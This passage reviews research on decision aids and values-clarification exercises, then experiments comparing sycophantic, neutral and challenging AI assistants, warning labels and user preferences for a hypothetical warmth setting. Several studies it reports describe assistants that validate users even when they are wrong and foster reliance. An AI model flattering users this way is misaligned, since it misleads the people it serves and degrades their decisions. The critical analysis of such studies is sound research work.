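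Recordings of the visits suggest why the early difference in preferences had so little effect. Treatment depended largely on the urologists' recommendations, which they based on the man's age and the grade of his tumour. In more than a third of visits, they didn't mention surveillance as an option. An AI user doesn't need anyone's agreement to change a setting, so a page that changes her preference is more likely to change the AI behaviour she gets.

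The booklets differed in so many ways that the trial can't show which difference mattered. Four of the researchers had also helped lead the development of the simple booklet. Even so, the trial found no sign that readers learn less from plain language.

### Exercises for weighing what matters

Even a clear explanation leaves people to work out for themselves which option suits them. A values-clarification exercise gives them a task that helps with this, such as filling in a worksheet or moving sliders. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, list 13 types, six of which would look like this for Ruth's warmth setting:

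| Exercise | What Ruth would do |
|---|---|
| Pros and cons | Mark which advantages and drawbacks of each setting matter to her |
| Rating | Rate the importance of candour, kindness and short answers on separate sliders |
| Ranking | Put the three goals in order |
| Allocating points | Divide 100 points among the goals |
| Discrete choice | Choose repeatedly between two imaginary assistants with different mixes of the goals |
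| Decision analysis | Say how much each goal matters, then see how well each setting fits |

The last type often uses a weighted sum. Suppose Ruth gives candour 45 points, kindness 40 and short answers 15. The tool has a score from 0 to 10 for each setting on each goal (the scores here are invented). For each setting, it multiplies each score by Ruth's weight for that goal and adds up the results.

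| Goal | Ruth's weight | Less warmth | Default | More warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | 45 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Kindness | 40 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Short answers | 15 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **630** | **645** | **630** |

For Default, the sum is 45 × 7 + 40 × 6 + 15 × 6 = 645, so Default fits her best. But moving only five points between candour and kindness changes the answer:

| Candour and kindness weights | Less warmth | Default | More warmth | Best fit |
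|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 35 | 660 | 650 | 605 | Less |
| 45 and 40 | 630 | 645 | 630 | Default |
| 40 and 45 | 600 | 640 | 655 | More |

If *c* is the weight on candour and short answers stay at 15, the three sums are 6*c* + 360 for Less, *c* + 600 for Default and 855 − 5*c* for More. Default has the highest sum only when *c* is between 42.5 and 48. Few people could say that precisely how much they value candour, and Ruth might give different weights on another day.

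But a mistake this close to a tie does little harm. If Ruth's true weight for candour is 50 and she picks Default, she gets 650 instead of 660. A good tool would show all three sums so she can see how close they are.

Errors in the tool's scores could matter more. If the "More warmth" setting should have scored 2 for candour instead of 4, its sum in the last row would fall from 655 to 575, and it would win only if Ruth's weight for candour fell below about 32. Ruth can't correct such an error, because she doesn't know how much candour the setting removes.

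A weighted sum also lets a large gain in kindness make up for any loss of candour. Some users would refuse that exchange, for example when asking about drug doses. A tool could let them set a minimum score. If Ruth required at least 5 for candour, the tool would rule out More before adding anything up.

### Whether the exercises improve choices

Witteman and colleagues pooled 11 trials that measured the match between values and choices, and found that exercises reduced the share of people who chose against their stated values by 4 percentage points (interval 2 to 6). The comparison groups received either no exercise or only information that might prompt them to think about their values. Decision analysis improved the match more than other types of exercise did.

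Much of this evidence comes from Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020), in *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?*. They tested 11 strategies in six online experiments with nearly 6,700 people, who all faced the same imaginary choice between two operations for colon cancer. Listing pros and cons made people feel less conflicted, but neither that nor rating scales improved the match between their values and their choice. Showing people which option fitted what mattered to them improved the match, and reduced conflict in the experiments that measured it.

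Exercises may work better when they show people what their values imply, but the evidence is not entirely consistent. The 2021 review found no significant difference between exercises that did this and those that didn't, or between exercises that made people confront trade-offs and those that didn't. With so few trials, these comparisons could easily miss a real difference. In the studies that compared exercises directly, those that showed people what their values implied did somewhat better, and participants preferred them. Witteman, Gavaruzzi and colleagues also judged this the most promising feature in an earlier review, *Effects of Design Features of Explicit Values Clarification Methods*, but only 3 of the 20 evaluations they covered had measured whether choices matched values. In one trial of 407 parents deciding about a flu vaccine, decision analysis did not improve that match at all.

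The way researchers measure whether choices match people's values may also favour tools that show how well each option fits those values. The tool works out the best option from a person's stated values, and the researcher then checks the person's choice against those same values. Someone who enters careless weights and follows the tool's suggestion would get a perfect score. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise and the outcome resemble each other. Patients in earlier experiments gave up their own preference when a doctor recommended something else, so some people may just be following the tool. A stronger test would ask people for their weights again some weeks later and check whether the choice still fits. For AI settings, the test would also have to allow for a possible gap between the priorities people state and the responses they rate highly.

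*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* tested an exercise in which people rate combinations of features and the computer adapts later questions to their answers. The exercise improved the match between people's values and their choices, but they felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted.

The results for regret are mixed. Five trials in the 2021 review reported on regret, and three found less of it after an exercise. In one trial, the reduction did not appear until a year after people had acted on their decision, which fits the suspicion that many trials measure regret too soon.

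## Trials and records of who uses decision tools and who benefits

Decision aids improve knowledge among disadvantaged patients, but the evidence that they narrow the gap with better-off patients is weak. Outside trials, many people who receive an aid never open it.

A tool can produce three separate inequalities. Clinicians may offer it to some groups less often, some groups may be less likely to use it, and some may learn less from it. The effects multiply, as these invented figures show:

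| | More educated people | Less educated people |
|---|---|---|
| Receive an offer | 60% | 40% |
| Use the tool if offered it | 60% | 45% |
| Knowledge gained by those who use it | 12 points | 15 points |
| Average gain across the whole group | 4.3 points | 2.7 points |

For the more educated group, the average gain is 0.6 × 0.6 × 12 = 4.3 points. The tool works better for the less educated people who use it, yet it widens the gap between the groups by 1.6 points. Most trials can't detect this because the researchers give the tool to everyone in the treatment group.

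### A bowel-screening aid for adults with low education

*A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening* (Smith, Trevena and colleagues, 2010) tested an aid designed for people with little schooling. The trial recruited 572 adults aged 55 to 64 in disadvantaged parts of New South Wales, Australia. The most educated had a trade certificate or had left school at about 16. Everyone received a kit by post to test for hidden blood in their stool at home. Two thirds also received the decision aid, which consisted of a booklet and DVD, while the rest received the national screening programme's standard booklet.

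The aid was written at a seventh-grade reading level, with short text, pictures, a glossary and a worksheet about what mattered to the reader. Its diagrams showed what would happen to 1,000 people over ten years with and without screening. The standard booklet was written at a ninth-grade level and stated only that regular testing could cut the risk of dying from bowel cancer by up to a third. That can be true even when few people benefit. If deaths fell from 6 per 1,000 to 4, the risk would be a third lower, but only 2 people in 1,000 would avoid dying of the disease.

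| Outcome | Decision aid | Standard booklet | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge | 56% | 19% | 37.5 higher (30 to 45) |
| Positive attitude to the test | 51% | 65% | 14 lower (5 to 23) |
| Completed the test | 59% | 75% | 16 lower (8 to 24) |
| Informed choice | 34% | 12% | 22 higher (15 to 29) |

People with the aid were also more likely to report no decisional conflict at all (51% against 38%), and they were no more anxious.

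Smith and colleagues scored informed choice with the Multidimensional Measure and published the number of people in each of its eight categories. Adding up the categories shows that 59% of people with the aid acted in line with their attitude, compared with 63% of people with the standard booklet. The aid therefore increased informed choice only by increasing knowledge, which may also be true of the pooled Cochrane result.

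Those two percentages are rough, because the researchers split attitudes at the middle of their sample. Scores could range from 6 to 30, and only 27 or more counted as positive. Someone who scored 26 was clearly in favour of the test, but if she completed it, the researchers counted her as acting against a negative attitude.

### Informed choice or fewer deaths

In this trial, the aid nearly tripled the share of informed choices in a group that health information often serves poorly, but it also led fewer people to take a test that prevents deaths. Whether the trial was a success depends on whether people judge the tool by informed choice or by health outcomes.

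Bekker (2010), in *Decision aids and uptake of screening*, an editorial published alongside the trial, took the second view. She argued that decision aids are appropriate when the best medical option is unclear, when patients' preferences are central, or when the options carry serious risks. Screening reduces deaths from bowel cancer, so she preferred "informed uptake", in which the material describes risks and benefits clearly but encourages people to take the test. She also suggested making the test easier, perhaps by adding disposable gloves to the kit.

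Smith and colleagues accept that their result creates a dilemma for policy makers. But they argue that figures like "up to one third" lead people to overestimate the benefit, and that if informed choice is a goal of good health care, people with little education should also be able to make informed choices.

For every 1,000 people invited, about 160 fewer took the test because of the aid. Smith and colleagues estimate that ten years of screening prevents a few deaths and causes a few hundred false alarms per 1,000 people screened. Suppose the figures are 2 and 200, and that people who skip this test never have another. By a rough calculation, the aid would then lead to about one extra death for every 3,100 people invited and spare about 100 of them a false alarm. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a good trade-off.

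The two sides also disagree about why fewer people took the test. Smith and colleagues think people learned how small their own chance of benefiting was. Bekker suggests that the aid gave the risks too much space, or that the effort of thinking the decision through put people off a test many find distasteful. If she is right, the lower uptake is partly a side effect of the aid and doesn't reflect what people want.

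The eight categories slightly support Bekker. Among people who had the aid, 62% of those with adequate knowledge completed the test, compared with 56% of those without it. If learning about the small benefit had discouraged people, the better-informed group should have completed the test less often. However, conscientious people may be more likely both to study a booklet and to return a kit, which could hide such an effect.

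Decision aids don't always reduce screening. The Danish trial *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening* sent a web-based aid to people who had not returned a sample within 45 days of their invitation. Of those sent the aid, 42% took the test, compared with 34% of those who received only the usual reminder. But the aid did not improve their knowledge, and the extra message may have worked as a second reminder.

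The same disagreement could arise over the warmth setting. Suppose a clear explanation of the trade-off led more users to choose More warmth, knowing that it would make their assistant less accurate. The explanation would increase both informed choices and wrong answers, so whether an AI company considered it a success would depend on which of the two it counted.

### Whether the gaps narrow

The Australian trial included nobody with a higher education, so it can't show whether the aid narrowed any gap between people with more and less education. *Do Interventions Designed to Support Shared Decision-Making Reduce Health Inequalities?* (Durand, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) reviews 19 studies, with 4,505 participants in total, that tested decision aids, coaching and similar help for disadvantaged groups. Seven of the studies compared disadvantaged people with others, and in five of those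 seven, gaps in outcomes such as knowledge or decisional conflict narrowed.

Those five studies are weaker evidence than they seem. Only two of the seven comparisons came from randomised trials, and the reviewers did not pool the results. A gap can also close because a test is too easy. If the better-educated group starts near full marks, its scores have little room to rise, so the other group will catch up even if both learn equally fast.

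The review's pooled results measure improvement within disadvantaged groups. The effect on knowledge was 0.94 standard deviations, but fell to 0.56 when the reviewers removed one extreme result from a study of 73 people. Across all outcomes, the effect averaged 0.32 in the randomised trials and 0.82 in the studies with weaker, quasi-experimental designs, so the weaker designs probably exaggerate the benefit.

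Muscat, Smith and colleagues (2021) examined 213 randomised trials of decision aids in *Addressing Health Literacy in Patient Decision Aids*. Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information. Only 25 of the trials had a mostly disadvantaged sample or analysed disadvantaged people separately. In the accepted manuscript, aids raised these patients' knowledge by 14.65 points out of 100 (9.48 to 19.83) and reduced their decisional conflict by 4.15 points (0.93 to 7.38). The gain in knowledge is slightly larger than the Cochrane average of 11.90 points for all patients, but the intervals overlap and the trials differ in many other ways. Disadvantaged patients clearly learn from decision aids, but finding out whether they catch up with other patients requires trials that include both groups.

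Ellermann, Hinneburg and colleagues (2024) found 12 trials of that kind for their review, *Can health information and decision aids decrease inequity in health care?* They excluded another 118 studies that had no analysis by social group. Most of the 12 trials found no difference in benefit between advantaged and disadvantaged people. The reviewers counted two results that favoured disadvantaged groups and three that favoured advantaged ones, all from three trials. One was the breast cancer grid trial, in which the grid narrowed the gap in knowledge between richer and poorer women but a gap in regret widened.

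None of the 12 trials was designed to be large enough to compare subgroups. Suppose researchers give an aid to 200 people and usual care to another 200, and knowledge scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% confidence interval for the aid's overall effect extends about 3.9 points either way. If half of each group has low literacy, the interval for the difference in the aid's effect between high- and low-literacy people extends about 7.8 points either way. The trial would easily detect an average gain of 12 points. But if the aid raised scores by 15 points for people with high literacy and 9 points for people with low literacy, the trial would probably miss the difference.

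Testing many subgroups creates the opposite problem. One of the three trials made 80 comparisons without adjusting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, about four would be significant by chance even if the aid worked equally well for everyone.

A trial with women who had lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, shows how mixed the results can be. *Individualized decision aid for diverse women with lupus nephritis (IDEA-WON)* compared an aid with a pamphlet and reported the share of women left with substantial decisional conflict:

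| Group | Pamphlet | Decision aid | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the English version | 43% | 7% | 36 points |
| Used the Spanish version | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
| Higher health literacy | 42% | 21% | 21 points |
| Lower health literacy | 58% | 39% | 19 points |
| More education | 43% | 16% | 27 points |
| Less education | 47% | 33% | 14 points |

The reduction was about the same at both levels of health literacy, but much larger for women who used the English version. Ellermann and colleagues note that few women preferred Spanish, so the Spanish figures are uncertain. The aid clearly improved the average conflict score for women with lower incomes and for those who had more trouble reading graphs. A reader could use this trial to argue either that decision aids narrow gaps or that they widen them.

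*What is the effect of a decision aid in potentially vulnerable parents?* compared a decision aid with usual care for the parents of 971 children with head injuries. Clinicians used the aid to discuss a brain scan with the parents. The researchers expected parents with high numeracy (skill with numbers) to learn more from the aid and parents with low health literacy to gain more trust in the doctor, but neither prediction held. Trust did rise more among socioeconomically disadvantaged parents, and conflict fell more among non-white parents, though both differences were close to the threshold for significance and could easily be chance.

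The best evidence that decision aids can widen the knowledge gap between more and less educated patients is an analysis that Ellermann and colleagues cite, which pooled individual patient records from seven Mayo Clinic trials. Aids used during the visit improved knowledge of risks more among patients with more education. Pooling the records makes this comparison more reliable than in any single trial. But a wider knowledge gap doesn't mean that less educated patients were worse off than without the aid.

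### Use in routine care

Trials tend to overstate how many people would use a tool in ordinary life. In the Australian trial, 78% of people given the aid said they had read the whole booklet, but they had agreed to take part and knew an interviewer would phone. Even so, fewer than half watched the DVD, and only one person used the list of suggested questions to talk to a doctor.

Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge*, tested an aid under more ordinary conditions. Ten US clinics that treat many disadvantaged patients switched at randomly chosen times from usual care to emailing patients a link to the aid before they saw the surgeon. Only 44% of patients in the decision-aid group looked at it. The group as a whole answered 69.6% of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 66.1% in usual care. The adjusted difference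 was 2.7 points, with an interval from 5.6 points lower to 11.0 higher.

Low use could explain much of this disappointing result. In the team's earlier pilot work, 85% of patients read the aid, and knowledge was about 14 points higher than with usual care. If the benefit is proportional to the share of patients who read the aid, 44% use would produce a gain of about 7 points, well within the interval. The pandemic had also disrupted the clinics' plans for introducing the aid.

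Patients in the decision-aid group nevertheless felt more informed, by 1.36 points on a 0-to-10 scale (0.18 to 2.55). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for whether patients had read anything, so perhaps receiving the link was reassuring in itself. Patients gave this rating before the consultation but took the knowledge test afterwards, so the surgeons may also have evened out what the two groups knew. Patients without a college degree scored about 6 points lower on knowledge but felt no less informed. Like Ruth, they would not stand out in a survey that measured only how informed people felt.

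The share of patients who use a decision tool varies widely with how clinicians introduce it. *Coaching patients in the use of decision and communication aids* describes a programme in which 68% of patients watched the videos they received and 82% read the booklets, compared with rates of 25% to 44% reported elsewhere. Many of the programme's patients had an appointment to list their questions with an intern before seeing the doctor, which gave them a deadline and a reason to read. The comparison is not randomised, so the programme's patients may have been keener from the start.

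Clinicians' opinions also affect who gets a tool. In *Views of general practice staff*, a study of a diabetes aid in 17 practices, staff made full use of the aid with 46% of patients on average, ranging from 0% to 75% between practices. The average was 25% in the four practices whose staff disagreed with the aid's content and 52% in the others.

There is weaker evidence that disadvantaged people are less likely to open a tool once they have received it. In the Danish trial, the aid was used by 45% of people with the least education, 42% of the middle group and 47% of those with the most. *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions* reports that 60% of patients with advanced pancreatic cancer used an online aid, and that users and non-users had similar characteristics at the start. The main difference was that users were more likely to have had a pause before the treatment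 decision (84% against 61%), so time to read may matter more than background.

Studies like these can miss the people least likely to use an online tool. The Danish researchers reached 283 of their 1,723 participants only by telephone. These people had lower incomes and less education, and 80% of them did not take the screening test. A study that relied on online questionnaires would have left them out. The US breast cancer trial excluded patients who needed an interpreter, so it can't show how the emailed link would have worked for them.

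### Whether tools widen gaps unless designed for low literacy

A common worry is that decision aids mainly help educated people, and so widen gaps unless they are designed for readers with low literacy. Many aids do neglect these readers. *Addressing Health Literacy in Patient Decision Aids* reports that all 11 aids the reviewers could obtain were written above a sixth-grade reading level. Ten were understandable by the reviewers' criteria, but only five made it clear enough what the reader should do. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* describes the same problem in online aids for preventing heart disease.

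Design also seems to affect how much people learn. Muscat and colleagues found that knowledge gains were larger in trials whose decision aids used strategies to reduce mental effort. They made this comparison after collecting the data, and the trials differed in other ways, so the finding is suggestive at best.

Tools that aren't specially designed for disadvantaged people don't always widen gaps. The 2014 review by Durand and colleagues included seven studies that compared groups. Gaps narrowed in five of them, but only three of the seven tools had been specially designed for disadvantaged people, so at least two of the other tools must have narrowed gaps. Most trials in the review by Ellermann and colleagues found no difference in either direction, although they could have missed a moderate one. In the trials that Muscat and colleagues pooled, disadvantaged patients learned a good deal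 from the aids, even though none of the aids the reviewers could check met the recommended reading level.

Designing for low literacy also does not guarantee that a gap will narrow. The Danish team designed their aid for people with little education, but screening rose by 17.1 points among the most educated and by 7.6 points among the least educated. Only 139 people were in the most educated group, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

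A randomised trial in the 2014 review gave 450 people the same facts about prostate cancer screening as either an entertaining programme or an audio booklet. People with low literacy had less decisional conflict with the entertaining version, while the format made no significant difference to people with high literacy. This is a reason for a settings page to give everyone the simple explanation first, with details available to those who want them, even if a more complex design wouldn't widen the gaps between users.

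## Experiments in which people choose among AI behaviours

When people try several AI assistants for personal advice without knowing how they differ, most prefer the one that agrees with them. But in an experiment on mostly economic decisions, people liked an extra-sycophantic assistant slightly less than an ordinary one. These experiments measure what people pick, how they feel or what they do afterwards, but none tests whether people made an informed choice of assistant that fitted their values.

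### Sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on personal advice. In one, 500 American adults described a personal situation and discussed it with three assistants, which they knew only as Models A, B and C. All three ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone and format. The sycophantic assistant supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. After three exchanges with each, people picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

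People chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the assistants made a significant difference. People who picked the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

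This was an active choice from an unlabelled menu. A sample may be the best kind of information for judging tone, but a user can't tell from three exchanges how often an assistant will let a bad plan pass. If Ruth tried all three assistants on her bakery plan, she would only learn that the sycophantic one had overlooked the rent if one of the others mentioned it.

The result also leaves open whether people wanted agreement or wanted to feel understood. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, came closer to separating the two. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. The advisors differed in whether they recommended the option that the person's values favoured, and in whether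 they argued from those values:

| Advisor | Recommended option | Reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reasons, opposite advice | Opposed the person's values | Matched the person's values | 40% |
| Full match | Matched | Matched | about 31% |
| Same advice, other reasons | Matched | Did not match | about 29% |

People may therefore accept disagreement from an assistant that seems to understand what they care about, which would help developers build one that is both warm and candid. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some people may already have preferred the "opposite" advice. The preference also weakened when participants imagined giving the advisors new tasks, for which no advisor was consistently the favourite.

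### Three weeks with an assigned assistant

In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or no AI. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with others. They also came closer to treating the assistant as equal to friends and family as a source of advice. Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic assistant raised people's standards for human company. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the assistant by 0.56 points, compared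 with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. The comparison is also between two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show that people would have been happier with no assistant. If the effect is real, a user would have trouble noticing it, because someone who finds her friends a little less satisfying than before is unlikely to suspect her assistant's settings.

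### An experiment in which extra sycophancy was less popular

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and estimating a tax bill. People first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning.

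The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the extra-sycophantic version. After each conversation, people rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. They knew this choice would take effect for 1% of participants.

| Outcome | Average across both chatbots | Change with extra sycophancy |
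|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, 1–5 | 3.52 | 0.07 lower |
| Enjoyment, 1–5 | 3.51 | 0.03 lower |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | 1.5 percentage points lower |

These effects are tiny, and the one on reuse was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. By comparison, people were about 5 points more likely to want the same chatbot again when it ran on GPT-5.2 than when it ran on the older GPT-4o. The experiment is good evidence that people did not strongly prefer extra sycophancy in these tasks, but only weak evidence that they disliked it.

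The ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who decided alone. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push such people further apart. The ordinary chatbot also made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. The extra-sycophantic version had almost no effect on the distance between the two groups. A sycophantic assistant can evidently still give people useful information, but it becomes less useful as it gets more sycophantic.

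### Why the two results differ

The two experiments offered people different comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a challenging one and with a neutral one stripped of validating language. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one. Both results could reflect a single preference for agreement up to a point.

Suppose a user is happiest when 66% of an assistant's arguments support her, and likes an assistant less the further it is from that figure. Take 50% for a neutral assistant, and use Conlon and Schwardmann's figures for the other two:

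| Assistant | Supporting arguments | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 16 points |
| Ordinary | 62% | 4 points |
| Extra sycophantic | 77% | 11 points |

She would choose the extra-sycophantic assistant over the neutral one, as most people did in the first experiment. She would also choose the ordinary assistant over the extra-sycophantic one, in line with the slight preference people showed in the second. Her ideal is invented, but Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that current models may already be close to the level of validation users like best.

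The subject matter probably contributes too. People who picked the sycophantic assistant said that it understood them, but an assistant needs to understand little about a person to help them estimate a tax bill. In the economic experiment, people were keener to consult the chatbot on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity.

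An earlier experiment on personal conflicts fits both explanations. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real dispute of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. People rated the sycophantic AI's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment combined a personal subject with a non-sycophantic comparison, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

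The researchers also asked different questions. Making people pick one of three assistants can turn a slight preference into a large majority. If everyone liked the sycophantic assistant a little more than the others, they would all pick it. The size of the 54.6% in the first experiment therefore can't be compared with the size of the 0.07-point drop in the second.

The best-supported explanation is that the two results came from different comparisons, which could account for both even if the subject of the questions had no effect. A proper test would offer neutral, ordinary and extra-sycophantic assistants for both personal and economic questions.

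Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several released in 2026, and every one gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. Default on a real warmth menu is therefore unlikely to be neutral. Warmth and sycophancy are different, but if they rise together, many users may gain little pleasure from More, and Less would move them towards the kind of assistant that most people in the first experiment did not choose.

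### What warning labels change

If people are drawn to sycophantic assistants, one remedy is to tell them what they are using. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a real conflict from their own life with the same sycophantic AI, under one of four conditions:

- no label
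- a banner saying that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a banner adding that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, plus a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being

The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The table shows how the other two compared with no label, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
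|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's morals | 0.18 lower | 0.16 lower |
| Trust in its performance | 0.11 lower | 0.11 lower |
| Likelihood of using it again | 0.15 lower | 0.11 lower |
| Belief that one was in the right (95% interval) | 0.08 lower (0.19 lower to 0.03 higher) | 0.09 lower (0.20 lower to 0.02 higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (95% interval) | 0.06 higher (0.05 lower to 0.17 higher) | 0.01 lower (0.12 lower to 0.09 higher) |

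The warnings had statistically significant effects on trust and reuse, but not on people's view of the conflict. However, the paper's title overstates this difference. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much as they reduced trust in the AI's performance. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and their intervals for this belief don't rule out an effect of that size.

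Still, the warnings could have undone only a small part of the AI's influence. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic AI made people feel more in the right by about 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. The interval around that figure implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points. The largest reduction within the intervals for the warnings, 0.20 standard deviations, would therefore be about 0.3 points, less than a third of the AI's effect.

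Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings had so little effect. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the labels didn't change those feelings. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Or a label may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more.

A label also lacks most of the features of a decision aid. These banners named one drawback of one assistant, without giving figures, describing an alternative or helping people work out what mattered to them. Participants had no other assistant to switch to.

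A decision aid for Ruth's warmth setting would describe Less, Default and More together. It would tell her what she might enjoy about a warm assistant and how many extra errors to expect, and ask how much each matters to her. She could then change the setting before the assistant influenced her. The trial didn't test a decision aid like this. Its closest measure was whether people expected to use the AI again, which both warnings reduced slightly. Information may therefore affect which assistant people choose more than how well they resist the one they are already talking to.

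### Getting the assistant one asked for

People may also like an assistant better because they chose it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then assigned partners at random, so only some people got their choice. Everyone knew whether their partner was an AI or a human. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the analysis covered 944 people across two experiments.

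When people chose the AI and got it, they rated the conversation higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and desire to continue than people who talked to a human did. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got the AI rated it higher than a human partner only on satisfaction. The AI's replies scored as equally empathetic in an automated check whether or not people had asked for the AI, so the difference seems to come from how people received the replies.

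This doesn't prove that choosing improved the experience. Shi and colleagues randomised the partner but not the preference, and people who choose an AI differ from those who don't. Before the conversation, they already thought of AI as less judgmental than humans and better at giving advice. To isolate the effect of choosing, researchers would have to randomise whether people get a choice.

In another experiment, people liked AI advice without having chosen it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a trial that recruited 600 people, 150 of them to act as human advisers. The rest decided how to split possible lottery winnings with a charity after talking to an AI, a person or nobody. Those with an adviser knew whether it was an AI or a person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed how people split the money. A donation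 decision is much less personal than a painful memory, which may be why it mattered less whether people had asked for an AI.

People may also become more attached to something they make themselves. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) randomly assigned 162 people to a companion chatbot with no avatar, an avatar they picked from seven pictures, or an avatar they designed by typing a description. After a ten-minute chat, people who had designed an avatar reported more rapport with the chatbot than those who had picked one (3.96 against 3.53 out of 5), but neither group differed significantly from people with no avatar. The abstract's statement that generating an avatar "boosted rapport" is therefore true only in comparison with picking one. Choosing an avatar also involves no value trade-off, so the study is weak evidence about behaviour settings.

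The same experiment gives a better reason to doubt that users can judge a setting from experience. For half of the participants, the chatbot adjusted its style to match theirs without telling them. People rated this version as less adaptive than the one that kept a fixed style, and were less satisfied with it. If users can misjudge a visible change in style, they could easily miss a small loss of accuracy.

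In a smaller study, *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people directly adjusted an assistant's personality. They rated their trust in the assistant at 3.85 afterwards, compared with 3.57 for their trust in automation in general before the study. This difference is weak evidence about the value of control, because people might trust a chatbot they have just used more than automation in general even if they couldn't adjust it.

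### How use changes later choices

Preferences are path-dependent when what people have used before affects what they choose next. Shi and colleagues asked people who had talked to either an AI or a human whether they would rather share a future emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

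It would be easy to conclude that five minutes with an AI had won people over. But the published group sizes make it possible to work out what the same people had chosen before the conversation, and they suggest otherwise:

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI for the future |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap came from people who talked to a human and then became more willing to do so again. The changes are approximate because one question concerned a past experience and the other a future one. Talking to a person changed people's preferences much more than talking to an AI did.

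There is better evidence of a shift towards AI in a longer trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI. They analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days and had been randomly assigned to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after, people said whether they would choose an AI to talk about personal issues:

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI at the start | Would choose AI after 28 days |
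|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Across all participants, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Talking to an AI about their lives apparently makes people want to confide in it, but talking to it about recipes or spreadsheets doesn't. The groups differed somewhat at the start, and the researchers adjusted for this. More than 2,500 people enrolled but not all of them completed the month, so those who did may have been unusually keen.

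People whose AI validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI at the end of the study. This correlation doesn't show that validation caused the choice, because people who already liked confiding in an AI may have prompted it to validate them more. If validation does cause part of the shift towards AI, using a warm setting could strengthen users' preference for it and make them more likely to leave it on.

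People can come to prefer the behaviour they are used to, which makes it harder to judge a setting by whether they keep it. If a user still has the warmth setting on "More" after six months, it may have suited her from the start, or the warm replies may have made anything cooler seem unfriendly. A default raises the same problem, since it determines which behaviour most users get used to. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record what users cared about before they first used the assistant.

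### Regret about a personalised assistant

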